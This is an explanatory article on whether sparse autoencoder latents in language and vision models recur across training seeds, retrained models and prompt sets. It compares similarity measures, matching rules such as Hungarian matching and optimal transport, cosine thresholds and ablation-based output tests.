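# Testing whether sparse autoencoder features recur across reruns and prompt sets of a language model

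## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what does it mean for one to recur?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. At any moment, that activity is a long list of numbers that nobody can read directly. The SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few parts from a dictionary of thousands or even millions. Many of these parts respond to something a person can name, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a model to explain its behaviour.

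Researchers often call these parts "features of the model", which implies that they would turn up again if somebody repeated the work. A recurrence test checks this by changing one thing, such as the random numbers that start the SAE's training or the texts that go into it, and looking for the same parts again.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of d numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither module overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the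 Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer ℓ as follows, leaving out the normalisation steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The vector at layer ℓ is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector a researcher reads at a chosen point, such as the residual stream after layer 8 or the output of one MLP.

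The d numbers are hard to interpret individually because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and, in the residual stream, no operation singles out the individual axes. SAEs rely on two hypotheses. The first, the usual working hypothesis, is that the model represents a property as a direction in activation space, so an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. The second, superposition, is that there are many more of these directions than d, so they cannot all be perpendicular. Barez and colleagues treat both as hypotheses that hold in some settings and fail in others.

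### How an SAE works

An SAE takes an activation h and computes two things:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}} h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each of the SAE's F learned units, or latents, and F is usually several times larger than d. For each latent i, the SAE takes the dot product of h and row i and adds a bias. The function σ then sets most of these results to zero. If the result for latent i after this step, z_i, is above zero, the latent fires with strength z_i. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column per latent. Each column is a direction in activation space, and the F columns together are called the dictionary. The SAE scales each column by its z_i, then adds the scaled columns and a final bias to get the reconstruction ĥ.

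Training lowers a loss with two terms, here in the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes codes that are not sparse, and α sets the weight of that penalty. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents on activations from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, over 300 million tokens. The average number of latents that fired per token was between 35 and 44 at every dictionary size.

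There are several ways to impose the sparsity. The oldest combines ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, with an L1 penalty, the sum of all the z_i. The L1 penalty is a substitute for counting the active latents, which would be ideal but provides no gradient for training. It also weakens latents that should fire strongly. Training could lower the penalty without increasing sparsity by shrinking every z_i and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate, so the standard recipe fixes each column at length one.

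A TopK sparse autoencoder drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the k largest latent values for each token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used this method on GPT-2 and GPT-4, with an extra loss term to revive dead latents (those that had not activated for 10 million tokens).

BatchTopK keeps the largest B·k values across a batch of B tokens, so some tokens get more latents than others. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of the beginning-of-text marker, which carries little information and activates few latents, whereas TopK would use all k. After training, a single threshold for all latents replaces the batch rule, so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch.

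JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. Its penalty counts the active latents. This count has no usable gradient, so training uses an approximation. Reaching a particular level of sparsity takes a lot of trial and error.

### A latent is not yet a feature

The SAE's loss rewards rebuilding activations from few latents and does not refer to what those latents mean. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that doing this well is separate from recovering some specified underlying structure. It therefore helps to distinguish latents from features. A latent is one learned unit of the SAE, made up of an encoder row and its decoder column. A feature is the property of the model's representation that the latent supposedly captures. Leask and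 colleagues likewise define a latent as a learned feature of the SAE rather than of the data.

The terms "feature" and "latent" are used loosely, even by authors who care about the difference. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reserve "feature" for the concept and call "shared latents" a misnomer, since two SAEs can share a concept but not a unit. Their 2025 preprint had formally defined a "shared latent", and the term is still useful for a latent with a close enough match in another SAE.

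Leask and colleagues give a toy example of how an SAE's latents can differ from a network's features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, so two fire on a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, so only one fires. The sparsity penalty favours the larger SAE's code because it is sparser, although "blue square" is not one of the six features that the network represents.

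A feature may have a readable label even if the model does not use it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues (2026) conclude that high automated interpretability scores do not guarantee that an SAE has recovered anything the model learned or computes with.

### Why identical dictionaries can look different

Suppose two SAEs have learned exactly the same latents. Their weights can still look nothing alike, because latents have no inherent order. To see this, take a trained SAE and a permutation matrix P, which reorders the entries of a vector. Reorder the encoder rows and biases with P, and the decoder columns to match:

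$$W'_{\mathrm{enc}} = P\,W_{\mathrm{enc}}, \qquad b'_{\mathrm{enc}} = P\,b_{\mathrm{enc}}, \qquad W'_{\mathrm{dec}} = W_{\mathrm{dec}} P^{\top}$$

If the permutation matrix P reorders an SAE's latents, the new code is z′ = Pz. The decoder gives W_dec PᵀPz = W_dec z, so the reconstruction of every activation is unchanged. (With JumpReLU, the thresholds must be reordered along with their latents.) Latent 1 of the first SAE may therefore be latent 9,000 of the second. Because the starting weights are random, there is no reason to expect two training runs to produce the same order.

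Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs from different seeds, the numbers that fix the random starting weights. Two of these SAEs each had a latent for adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes". The latents' decoder directions were nearly parallel, but one latent was at position 1817 and the other at position 66. Comparing the SAEs position by position would have wrongly suggested that the feature had not recurred.

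Scale can also make equivalent SAEs look different. In a ReLU network, multiplying a latent's input by a positive number and dividing its output by the same number doesn't change the result. Fixing the decoder columns at length one removes this freedom. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) accordingly treat two dictionaries as equivalent if reordering and rescaling the columns of one produces the other. Any comparison of SAEs therefore begins by matching latents, using a rule for which ones to pair and how similar they must be.

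### Four different tests

"Does the feature recur?" can mean at least four things, depending on what the experimenter changes.

| Test | Language model | SAE | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New SAE seed | same | retrained from other starting weights | same |
| New language model | retrained with another seed | retrained on the new model's activations | same |
| New training prompts | same | retrained | different |
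| New evaluation prompts | same | same | different |

In their new-seed test, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and varied only the starting weights. If a latent has no match under these conditions, the cause cannot be the model or the texts, so training must have settled on a different solution. This is possible because the loss has many local optima. It is still unclear what is missing. Gerasimov and colleagues ask whether the direction is absent from the second dictionary, or whether the second SAE covers the same region of activation space with different directions. In the latter case, the region would recur across runs even though the individual latent does not.

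Retraining the language model tests whether a feature recurs across models in general, or at least across models with the same design and training data. A latent that fails this test may still be a good feature of the first model, because the second may do the same job in another way. The two models could also hold the same features in rotated coordinates, since nothing fixes the axes of the residual stream, and a direct comparison of directions would then miss all of them. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that SAEs failed badly when moved directly between nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, and attributes the failure to such a rotation.

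If a latent disappears when an SAE is trained on new prompts, the most likely cause is that those prompts lack the text it responds to. One of Paulo and Belrose's latents responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An SAE trained only on cooking recipes would have no examples from which to learn it, whatever the language model represents. Some latents would also disappear with a new seed alone, so only losses beyond that baseline count as an effect of the texts. Those losses show that latents depend on the text sample, but not whether the model has the features. Using the same seed for both SAEs doesn't solve the problem, because shared starting weights can themselves make the latents match. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection, started from the same seed, and they think that another team's good matches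 between SAEs on neighbouring layers probably depended on it.

The last test runs the same SAE on other prompts. The latent is unchanged, so no matching is necessary, but it may fire in different cases. If it never fires, the new texts may not contain the property. If it fires on something else, the label was wrong or too narrow. A latent can also stay silent when the property is present. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that fails to fire on "short" because a more specific latent for that word fires instead, a problem known as absorption. The sparsity rule could also cause silence, because BatchTopK's threshold comes from the training data and may be too high for texts on which activations are weaker. Neither kind of silence would show that the model has stopped representing the property.

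### Why one dictionary is not enough

A latent in a single SAE might reflect the model, the sample of text, or an accident of the training run, and examining that SAE alone can't distinguish these possibilities. This hardly matters for some purposes. Someone who wants to use a latent to change a model's output can test whether it does. But "the model has a feature for X" is a claim about the model, so it needs support from at least one other SAE.

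The claim also has practical consequences. Research groups publish SAEs for others to reuse, and Song and colleagues warn that work such as steering a model, removing a bias or unlearning a topic may rest on artefacts of one seed. Barez and colleagues note that if two SAE designs differ by less than two seeds of the same design do, the difference may have nothing to do with the design. Both problems are realistic, since the reported overlap between seeds falls as low as 30 per cent.

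Recurrence is only one check among several. Lamsiyah and colleagues state that it does not validate a feature's meaning. Song and colleagues want researchers to report it routinely when they design, benchmark or share SAEs, but say it cannot replace tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. To test faithfulness, a researcher has to intervene on the model, for example by switching the latent off and seeing whether the corresponding concept disappears from the output.

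### A list of true features, or one useful decomposition?

How much a failed recurrence test matters depends on what an SAE is supposed to deliver. On one reading, it should deliver a list of the model's true features. This reading assumes that activations arise as h = D\*z\* + ε, where D\* is a real dictionary, z\* is a sparse code and ε is a little noise, and that a good SAE finds D\* up to order and scale. Part of the appeal is safety, since one might hope to use a full list of features to verify that a model will never lie. Leask and colleagues call such a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit splits into smaller parts). *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) interprets "unique" as an absence of variation across runs, and this is the part that reruns can test. On this reading, a latent that fails to recur points to a defect in the SAE or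 its training.

The other view is that an SAE provides one useful way among several to divide activation space. Paulo and Belrose hold this view. Leask and colleagues, who lean towards it, found that a latent for "Einstein" decomposes into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and they advise researchers to choose whatever dictionary size suits the task. On this view, one would roughly expect different seeds to give different dictionaries. An SAE can still be useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

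Theory doesn't settle whether SAEs should learn the same features each time. Classical results guarantee that the true dictionary can be recovered if its directions are close enough to perpendicular, but Barez and colleagues doubt that language models meet this condition. Song and colleagues are more hopeful. They show that two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary under certain conditions, including near-perfect reconstruction, and argue that carefully designed SAEs come fairly close to doing so in practice. But nobody can verify one of the conditions on a real model, because it concerns the hidden process that generates the data.

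A recurrence score alone does not decide between the readings either. Leask and colleagues found that 94 per cent of latents had a close counterpart in another SAE of the same size, yet larger SAEs contained latents that the smaller ones had missed, so a dictionary can be highly repeatable and still incomplete. Conversely, SAEs can recover the true directions well and still disagree noticeably with one another. Song and colleagues found this in synthetic data with planted directions, using SAEs that had more latents than there were directions.

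## When do two latents count as the same feature?

The result of a recurrence test can depend heavily on the similarity measure, the method of pairing latents and the cut-off for a match. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) applied two common similarity measures to the same SAEs with the same cut-off. About 1 per cent of latents recurred on one measure and about 30 per cent on the other.

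### Four measures of similarity

Two SAEs, A and B, are trained on activations from the same point in the same language model. Latent i of A has encoder row w_i, decoder direction d_i and firing strength z_i. The same quantities for latent j of B are w′_j, d′_j and z′_j. All decoder directions have length one.

The decoder cosine compares the directions that the two latents add to the reconstruction:

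$$s_{\mathrm{dec}}(i,j) = \langle d_i, d'_j \rangle$$

The cosine similarity between two latents' directions equals 1 if the directions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. It depends only on the SAE weights, so anyone with both SAEs can compute it without running the language model.

The encoder cosine does the same for the encoder rows, which have no fixed length, so the formula divides by their lengths:

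$$s_{\mathrm{enc}}(i,j) = \frac{\langle w_i, w'_j \rangle}{\lVert w_i \rVert\, \lVert w'_j \rVert}$$

Comparing the encoder rows of two latents takes little compute and gives a rough guide to whether they fire on the same inputs. The encoder row largely determines when a latent fires, but the latent's bias or threshold also matters, as does competition from other latents in a TopK SAE.

Co-activation measures firing directly. A researcher runs both SAEs on the same tokens, records how strongly each latent fires, and computes

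$$\rho(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z'_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_j'^2]}}$$

where E is the average over tokens. The result is 1 if the two firing strengths are proportional on every token and 0 if the latents never fire together. The formula doesn't subtract the means, so latents that fire often get some credit for nothing. Two unrelated latents that each fire at a constant strength on a random quarter of all tokens score 0.25.

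Effect similarity compares what happens to the model's output when a researcher removes each latent. Let g be the part of the model that comes after the SAE's position, so that g(h) is the output for activation h. The output could be the logits, which are the model's scores for each possible next token. Removing latent i changes the output by

$$e_i(h) = g(h - z_i d_i) - g(h)$$

and the similarity of two such changes is

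$$s_{\mathrm{eff}}(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\langle e_i, e'_j \rangle}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_i\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e'_j\rVert^2}}$$

This is the most expensive of the four, because the later layers have to run again for every latent.

All four measures are cosines, so they don't measure magnitude. If latent j has the same directions as latent i and fires on the same tokens, but always half as strongly, the decoder cosine, encoder cosine and co-activation are still 1. Anyone who wants to swap one latent for the other has to check magnitude separately.

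### Same direction, different tokens

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the measures can disagree even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. The decoder cosine can be 1 while co-activation is 0, or 0 while co-activation is 1.

The proof consists of two small examples. In the first, every activation is a multiple of a single direction u, so h = su, where the strength s is sometimes below 2 and sometimes above. SAEs A and B each have two latents, both with decoder direction u. The "weak" latent fires with strength s when s is at most 2, and the "strong" latent fires with strength s when s is larger. Exactly one of them fires on any activation and adds su, so each SAE reconstructs h exactly. The weak latent of A and the strong latent of B have a decoder cosine of 1, but they never fire on the same token, so their co-activation is 0.

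For the opposite case, let every activation be s(u + v), where u and v are perpendicular. One latent adds su and another adds sv, so reconstruction is again perfect. The latents always fire together with equal strength, so their co-activation is 1, but their decoder cosine is 0.

These examples show only what is possible. The proof sets the firing strengths directly, so it doesn't show that training would produce them. In the first example, a plain ReLU encoder could not produce the weak latent, because that latent has to switch off as its input grows. In practice the measures tend to be correlated. Paulo and Belrose found a strong correlation between encoder and decoder cosines across matched latents. But neither a high decoder cosine nor a low reconstruction error guarantees similar firing.

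Suvorikova and colleagues also work out how effect similarity depends on the other measures. Suppose that removing a latent is a small enough change for the later layers to act on it like a fixed matrix J. Then

$$s_{\mathrm{eff}}(i,j) \approx \rho(i,j)\,\cos(J d_i,\, J d'_j)$$

Two latents have similar effects only if they fire together and their directions are still similar after the later layers have transformed them. Since a cosine is never above 1, effect similarity can't exceed co-activation, so two latents that rarely fire together can't have the same effect token by token, however close their directions are.

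Because of the second factor, two latents with a high decoder cosine can have opposite effects on the output. For example, the directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, scaled to length one, have a cosine of 0.98. If J maps u to zero, only the v parts reach the output, and these have opposite signs, so removing one latent pushes the output in the opposite direction to removing the other. Perpendicular directions can also have identical effects if J maps them to the same place. Real later layers aren't a fixed matrix, and the formula gets less accurate as the removed contribution grows, so these examples show how a decoder cosine could mislead but not how often it does.

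### Nearest neighbour or one to one

Once there is a similarity score for every pair, a researcher has to decide which latents to pair. Here are made-up decoder cosines for two SAEs with three latents each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Nearest-neighbour matching matches each latent in A to the most similar latent in B, even if several latents in A share a match. For example, suppose A1 matches B1 with a similarity of 0.95, A2 also matches B1 at 0.80, and A3 matches B3 at 0.40. With a threshold of 0.7, two of the three latents in A count as recurring.

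One-to-one matching allows each latent of B only one partner and uses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Here that pairing is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.95 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1.65. Giving B1 to A2 instead lowers the total to 1.30. Now only A1's match has a similarity above 0.7, so one latent in three recurs.

The two rules give different results for A2, and it isn't obvious which is right. If one feature of the model is split between A1 and A2 in A but kept whole in B, then B does contain what A2 captures but has no separate latent for it. Nearest-neighbour matching tests whether B has anything like a given latent in A, while one-to-one matching tests whether each latent in A has its own counterpart in B.

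The result of nearest-neighbour matching also depends on whether one starts from A or B. Starting from B, the best match for B1 is A1 (0.95), for B2 it is A2 (0.30), and for B3 it is A3 (0.40), so one latent in three recurs, compared with two when starting from A. A study that uses this rule should report both directions.

The Hungarian algorithm is the standard way to find the best one-to-one pairing. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents, but it is still feasible for large SAEs. Song and colleagues matched two dictionaries of 65,536 latents in a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor. The algorithm can miss close matches, however, because it maximizes the total cosine similarity and not the number of close pairs. Suppose A1 has cosines of 0.90 and 0.65 with B1 and B2, and A2 has 0.68 and 0.10. The algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because 0.65 + 0.68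 is more than 0.90 + 0.10. Neither pair reaches 0.7, even though A1 and B1 have a cosine of 0.90.

Such conflicts seem to be rare in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose compared the two rules on their SAEs and found that the vast majority of latents had the same similarity score under both, and that the share scoring above 0.7 hardly changed. They prefer one-to-one matching on principle because it prevents many latents from being matched to the same partner.

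### Following a latent that splits

Both rules give each latent a single partner, so they handle splitting poorly, where one latent of A corresponds to several more specific latents of B. Suppose A has one latent for percent signs and B has four, each for percent signs in a different kind of text. One-to-one matching pairs A's latent with one of the four and has to pair the other three with unrelated latents.

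Suvorikova and colleagues use optimal transport to match the latents of A with those of B. The method comes from the problem of moving a pile of earth into a set of holes with the least work. Each latent of A has a certain amount of mass to send, each latent of B can receive a certain amount, and one latent of A can split its mass among several latents of B.

A latent's mass is its share of the SAE's total energy, where the energy of latent i is E[z_i²], the average squared size of its contribution. Write a_i for the shares in A and b_j for those in B. The cost of moving a unit of mass from i to j is 2(1 − ρ(i,j)), so moving mass is free between latents with identical firing patterns and costs 2 between latents that never fire together. The transport plan P is a table in which P_ij is the mass that moves from i to j. It minimizes

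$$\sum_{i,j} 2\bigl(1-\rho(i,j)\bigr)\,P_{ij} \;+\; \varepsilon\, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\Vert\, a \otimes b)$$

subject to row i adding up to a_i and column j adding up to b_j. The KL term (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are) makes the plan easier to compute and more stable. It pulls P towards a plan in which every latent spreads its mass over all of B in proportion to the energy there, and ε sets how strong the pull is. If every latent has equal mass, ε is zero and the SAEs are the same size, the method reduces to one-to-one matching.

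The plan's total cost measures how far apart the dictionaries are and equals the sum of each latent's contribution. The fraction P_ij / a_i is the share of latent i's mass that the plan sends to latent j.

In an idealized split, the parent latent and its children have the same decoder direction, and exactly one child fires whenever the parent would, with the same strength. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the transport plan sends each child the share of the parent's energy that the child accounts for, so each of four equal children receives a quarter. A threshold handles this case badly. At 0.7, a threshold on co-activation would match none of the four children, because the parent's co-activation with each child is the square root of that child's share, or 0.5. A threshold on decoder cosine would match all four, because every cosine is 1. Under transport, the split still makes the two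 dictionaries look different overall, because each quarter moves at a transport cost of 1, halfway between the values for identical and unrelated latents.

For absorption, take the earlier example of a latent for words starting with S and another for "short". Suppose both fire on "short" in SAE A, while in SAE B the "short" latent has absorbed the general latent's contribution and fires alone on that word. If "short" accounts for a tenth of the general latent's energy in A, the plan sends nine tenths of that latent to B's general latent and one tenth to B's "short" latent. A threshold would miss the change, because the two general latents still have a co-activation of 0.95.

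For the specific latent, the decoder cosine can instead be misleadingly low. B's "short" latent fires on the same tokens as A's, in proportion, so their co-activation is exactly 1. But its decoder direction also includes some of the general feature's direction. If the two latents in A fire equally strongly on "short", the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.71. If the general latent fires twice as strongly, the cosine is 0.45, and someone comparing only decoder directions would conclude that the latent for "short" had disappeared.

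These fractions hold for isolated pairs of latents as ε approaches zero. In a full dictionary, all the latents share the same mass, and the penalty spreads it over more pairs. Suvorikova and colleagues measured this spread on SAEs with 64 latents, trained on TinyStories-1M, a very small model of children's stories. Each latent effectively spread its mass over 2.7 latents of another SAE with ε at 0.03, and over 24 with ε at 0.30. Most of the spread at 0.30 can't be splitting, because when they compared an SAE with itself at that setting, only 69 per cent of the mass stayed on the same latent. At 0.10, which they used for examining individual latents, 99.8 per cent did.

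One of their examples shows a graded match, which a yes-or-no criterion would have to count as either the same feature or two different ones. Two SAEs each had a latent whose top tokens included "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, nearly 99 per cent of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 55 per cent of the second latent's mass, so the second latent evidently represented other things too.

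Weighting by energy favours strong, frequent latents, but weak ones still contribute much of the total cost. Across GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a larger TinyStories model, the weakest latents, which together held 10 per cent of the energy, produced 28 to 40 per cent of the total cost. The strongest latents, which held half the energy, produced only 16 to 29 per cent.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses optimal transport differently, to measure the distance between two individual latents. The method takes the tokens on which a latent fires most strongly and treats the model's activations there as a cloud of points, giving more weight to points where the latent fires more strongly. The distance between two latents is the least movement needed to turn one cloud into the other. This helps when the SAEs come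 from different layers, whose decoder directions aren't directly comparable. It also doesn't require the latents to fire on exactly the same tokens. The method then matches each latent to its nearest neighbour, so it doesn't divide a latent among several partners.

### Three common scores

Most studies still use simpler scores based on cosines. The oldest of these is the mean maximum cosine, the average similarity after nearest-neighbour matching. With F latents in A,

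$$\mathrm{MMC}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{F} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \max_j\; s_{\mathrm{dec}}(i,j)$$

In the table of three latents above, this is 0.72 from A to B and 0.55 from B to A.

Song and colleagues propose the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), the average after one-to-one matching. For two SAEs of the same size,

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{F}\, \max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \bigl|\, s_{\mathrm{dec}}(i, \pi(i)) \,\bigr|$$

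where π runs over all the ways to give each latent of A its own partner in B. In the table this is 0.55. The score ignores the latents' order and scale. The absolute value means that a direction and its exact opposite count as identical. This is standard in dictionary learning, where codes can be negative, but it is slightly too generous for SAEs with non-negative codes. Such an SAE can't replace a latent with one that points the opposite way.

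PW-MCC is an average, so it reveals little about individual latents. A score of 0.8 could mean that every latent has a match with a cosine similarity of 0.8, or that four fifths of the latents have perfect matches and the rest have none. Song and colleagues warn that the average can hide a long tail of unstable latents, and in their experiments they also break the score down by how often latents fire.

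Paulo and Belrose instead count shared latents. They run the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on decoder cosines and once on encoder cosines. A latent is shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. This is stricter than a decoder threshold alone, and it partly guards against pairing latents that have the same decoder direction but fire on different tokens. When the two matchings gave a latent different partners, the cosines were usually low anyway. Because the criterion gives a yes or no for each latent, it also gives a reappearance rate over many reruns, which is the share of reruns in which the latent has a match.

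### Is 0.7 the right threshold?

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and the matched direction accounts for 49 per cent of the original direction's squared length. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions rarely have a cosine close to that, so the standard is stricter than it sounds.

Paulo and Belrose chose a threshold of 0.7 because the cosines of matched latents in their data formed two humps, one high and one low, and 0.7 was a reasonable place to separate them. In their examples, two latents for percent signs had an average cosine of 0.75, while a latent for abbreviated places and institutions in legal citations had a cosine of 0.44 with its supposed partner, a latent for punctuation. These examples fit the threshold but aren't evidence for it, because when Paulo and Belrose selected pairs below 0.7, they deliberately favoured those with a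 good explanation for one latent and a bad one for the other.

Song and colleagues came closer to testing this. They matched the latents of two TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, generated an explanation of each latent, and asked a language model to rate the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10.

| Decoder cosine | Mean similarity of explanations | Share of matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
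| 0.58 to 1 | 8.3 | 83% |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 4.1 | 9% |
| 0.20 to 0.34 | 3.3 | 6% |
| 0.11 to 0.20 | 2.2 | 2% |
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 1.7 | under 1% |

The ratings jump between the top two rows, which supports a threshold somewhere in that region. We can't use them to choose between 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, because the top row covers that whole range and contains 83 per cent of the pairs. Each average is also based on only 20 sampled pairs.

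A similarity of 0.7 also means different things for different measures, which accounts for the 1 per cent and the 30 per cent. For their TinyStories-1M SAEs, Suvorikova and colleagues matched each latent to its nearest neighbour in another SAE and counted the matches with a similarity of at least 0.7. By decoder cosine, 1.1 per cent of latents passed. By co-activation, 29 per cent passed on stories about families and 31 per cent on stories about animals. These SAEs are unusual in that they have as many latents as the model has dimensions, and a quarter of the latents fire on every token, which inflates co-activation. The gap would probably be smaller in a typical SAE, but a threshold that suits one measure or one set of SAEs may still not suit another.

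### Removing a latent and its match

One way to check a threshold is to see whether the pairs of latents above it do the same thing. The most direct evidence so far comes from vision models, not language models. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on DINOv2, which turns an image into one vector per patch, and on SigLIP, which was trained on images paired with text. Each of the three settings had five SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Li sampled 128 latents from each SAE and used decoder cosine to match them one to one with latents in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

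For each pair, Li removed the original latent and ran the rest of the model, then did the same with its match. The output error compares the two changes:

$$\text{output error} = \frac{\sum \lVert e'_j - e_i \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert e_i \rVert^2}$$

The sums cover every part of the output for 500 images not used to train the SAEs. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, a limit Li fixed before measuring the three settings. Unlike effect similarity, this test accounts for the size of the change. If removing the match changes the output in the right direction but by only half the right amount, the effect similarity is 1, but the output error is exactly 0.25, so the pair only just passes.

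| Setting | Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Share of these that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

Almost no pairs passed in the control comparisons, so the successes aren't due to chance. The exact limit isn't critical. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 7.5 per cent of pairs passed with a limit of 0.1 and 16.3 per cent with a limit of 0.5. That layer may do so much worse than the others because more layers follow it, but its SAEs are also much denser, with about 550 latents active at once.

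The results support 0.7 as a minimum. In these settings, none of the 3,814 pairs in which at least one cosine was below 0.7 passed the output test. Reaching 0.7 on both cosines is much weaker evidence that two latents match. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs that did so failed the test. Using a separate setting, Li found that thresholds of 0.71 for the encoder cosine and 0.96 for the decoder cosine best predicted the outcome. The usual cut-off looks about right for encoder rows and far too low for decoder directions, at least if the aim is for one latent to be able to replace the other.

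It is possible to see why from the latents' contributions at the layer where the SAE operates, before any later layers run. Latent i adds z_i d_i to the activation and its match adds z′_j d′_j. Take the squared distance between these contributions, sum it over all tokens, and divide by the squared size of latent i's contribution. Because the decoder directions have length one, this layer error simplifies to

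$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the co-activation and r is the overall firing strength of the match divided by that of the original. The error is small only if all three are near 1. With the same limit of 0.25:

| r | c | ρ | Layer error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | passes |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.86 | fails |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | just passes |
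| 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.60 | fails |

The top two rows have the same high decoder cosine, and only the firing pattern distinguishes the good substitute from the bad one. The bottom row shows that a decoder cosine of 0.7 is too low. Even if two latents fire in perfect proportion, the error is 0.60, and rescaling the match reduces it only to 0.51. A match needs a decoder cosine of at least 0.87 to pass, however well the firing agrees.

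Li also built an extreme version of the second row. He copied each SAE and shuffled the encoder rows among the latents, leaving every decoder direction in place. Each latent then had a partner with a decoder cosine of 1 but the wrong encoder. None of the 640 pairs passed in any setting.

The layer error predicted the output test well. It made 23 to 34 wrong predictions per setting, while the two fitted cosine thresholds made 57 to 86. Li added this rule after seeing the first results, but it remained more accurate than the thresholds on new images and on a new sample of latents. It is also faster than the output test, taking about a hundredth of a second per pair at layer 6 of DINOv2 instead of about a second. It can't replace the output test entirely, because later layers may magnify a small difference. One pair had a layer error of only 0.178 but an output error of 0.451, and the disagreement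 persisted on images that weren't used to find it.

These experiments also tested whether splitting explains the failed pairs. If a latent's function had been divided among several latents of the other SAE, removing the right combination of them should have reproduced the original effect. Li tried this with up to eight latents chosen one at a time, and with a weighted sum of all the latents in the other SAE. The weighted sum raised the number of passes from 1,790 to 1,852 in the half-width setting, and from 304 to 345 at layer 6 of DINOv2. So splitting explains few of the failures there, and a method that follows splits would recover few of the failed latents. Language models may be different, so these pass rates may not hold for them.

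### Which criterion for which claim

The right criterion depends on what a researcher wants to say about the latents.

| Claim | Suitable criterion |
|---|---|
| Training produces much the same dictionary each time | PW-MCC, reported with the spread of the matched cosines |
| This latent comes back as a unit of its own | One-to-one matching with thresholds on both encoder and decoder cosines |
| Some latent in the other SAE responds to the same text | Nearest neighbour by co-activation, on a stated set of texts |
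| The latent's role survives but several latents share it | Transport fractions with a small ε |
| An edit using this latent would work with its counterpart | Output test |

None of these establishes that two latents mean the same thing. Suvorikova and colleagues say so about transport fractions, and Song and colleagues regard similar explanations as only partial evidence that two latents are equally useful in practice. Li tried to compare meanings by naming latents after the objects they responded to in labelled photographs, but couldn't because more than nine in ten latents got no name.

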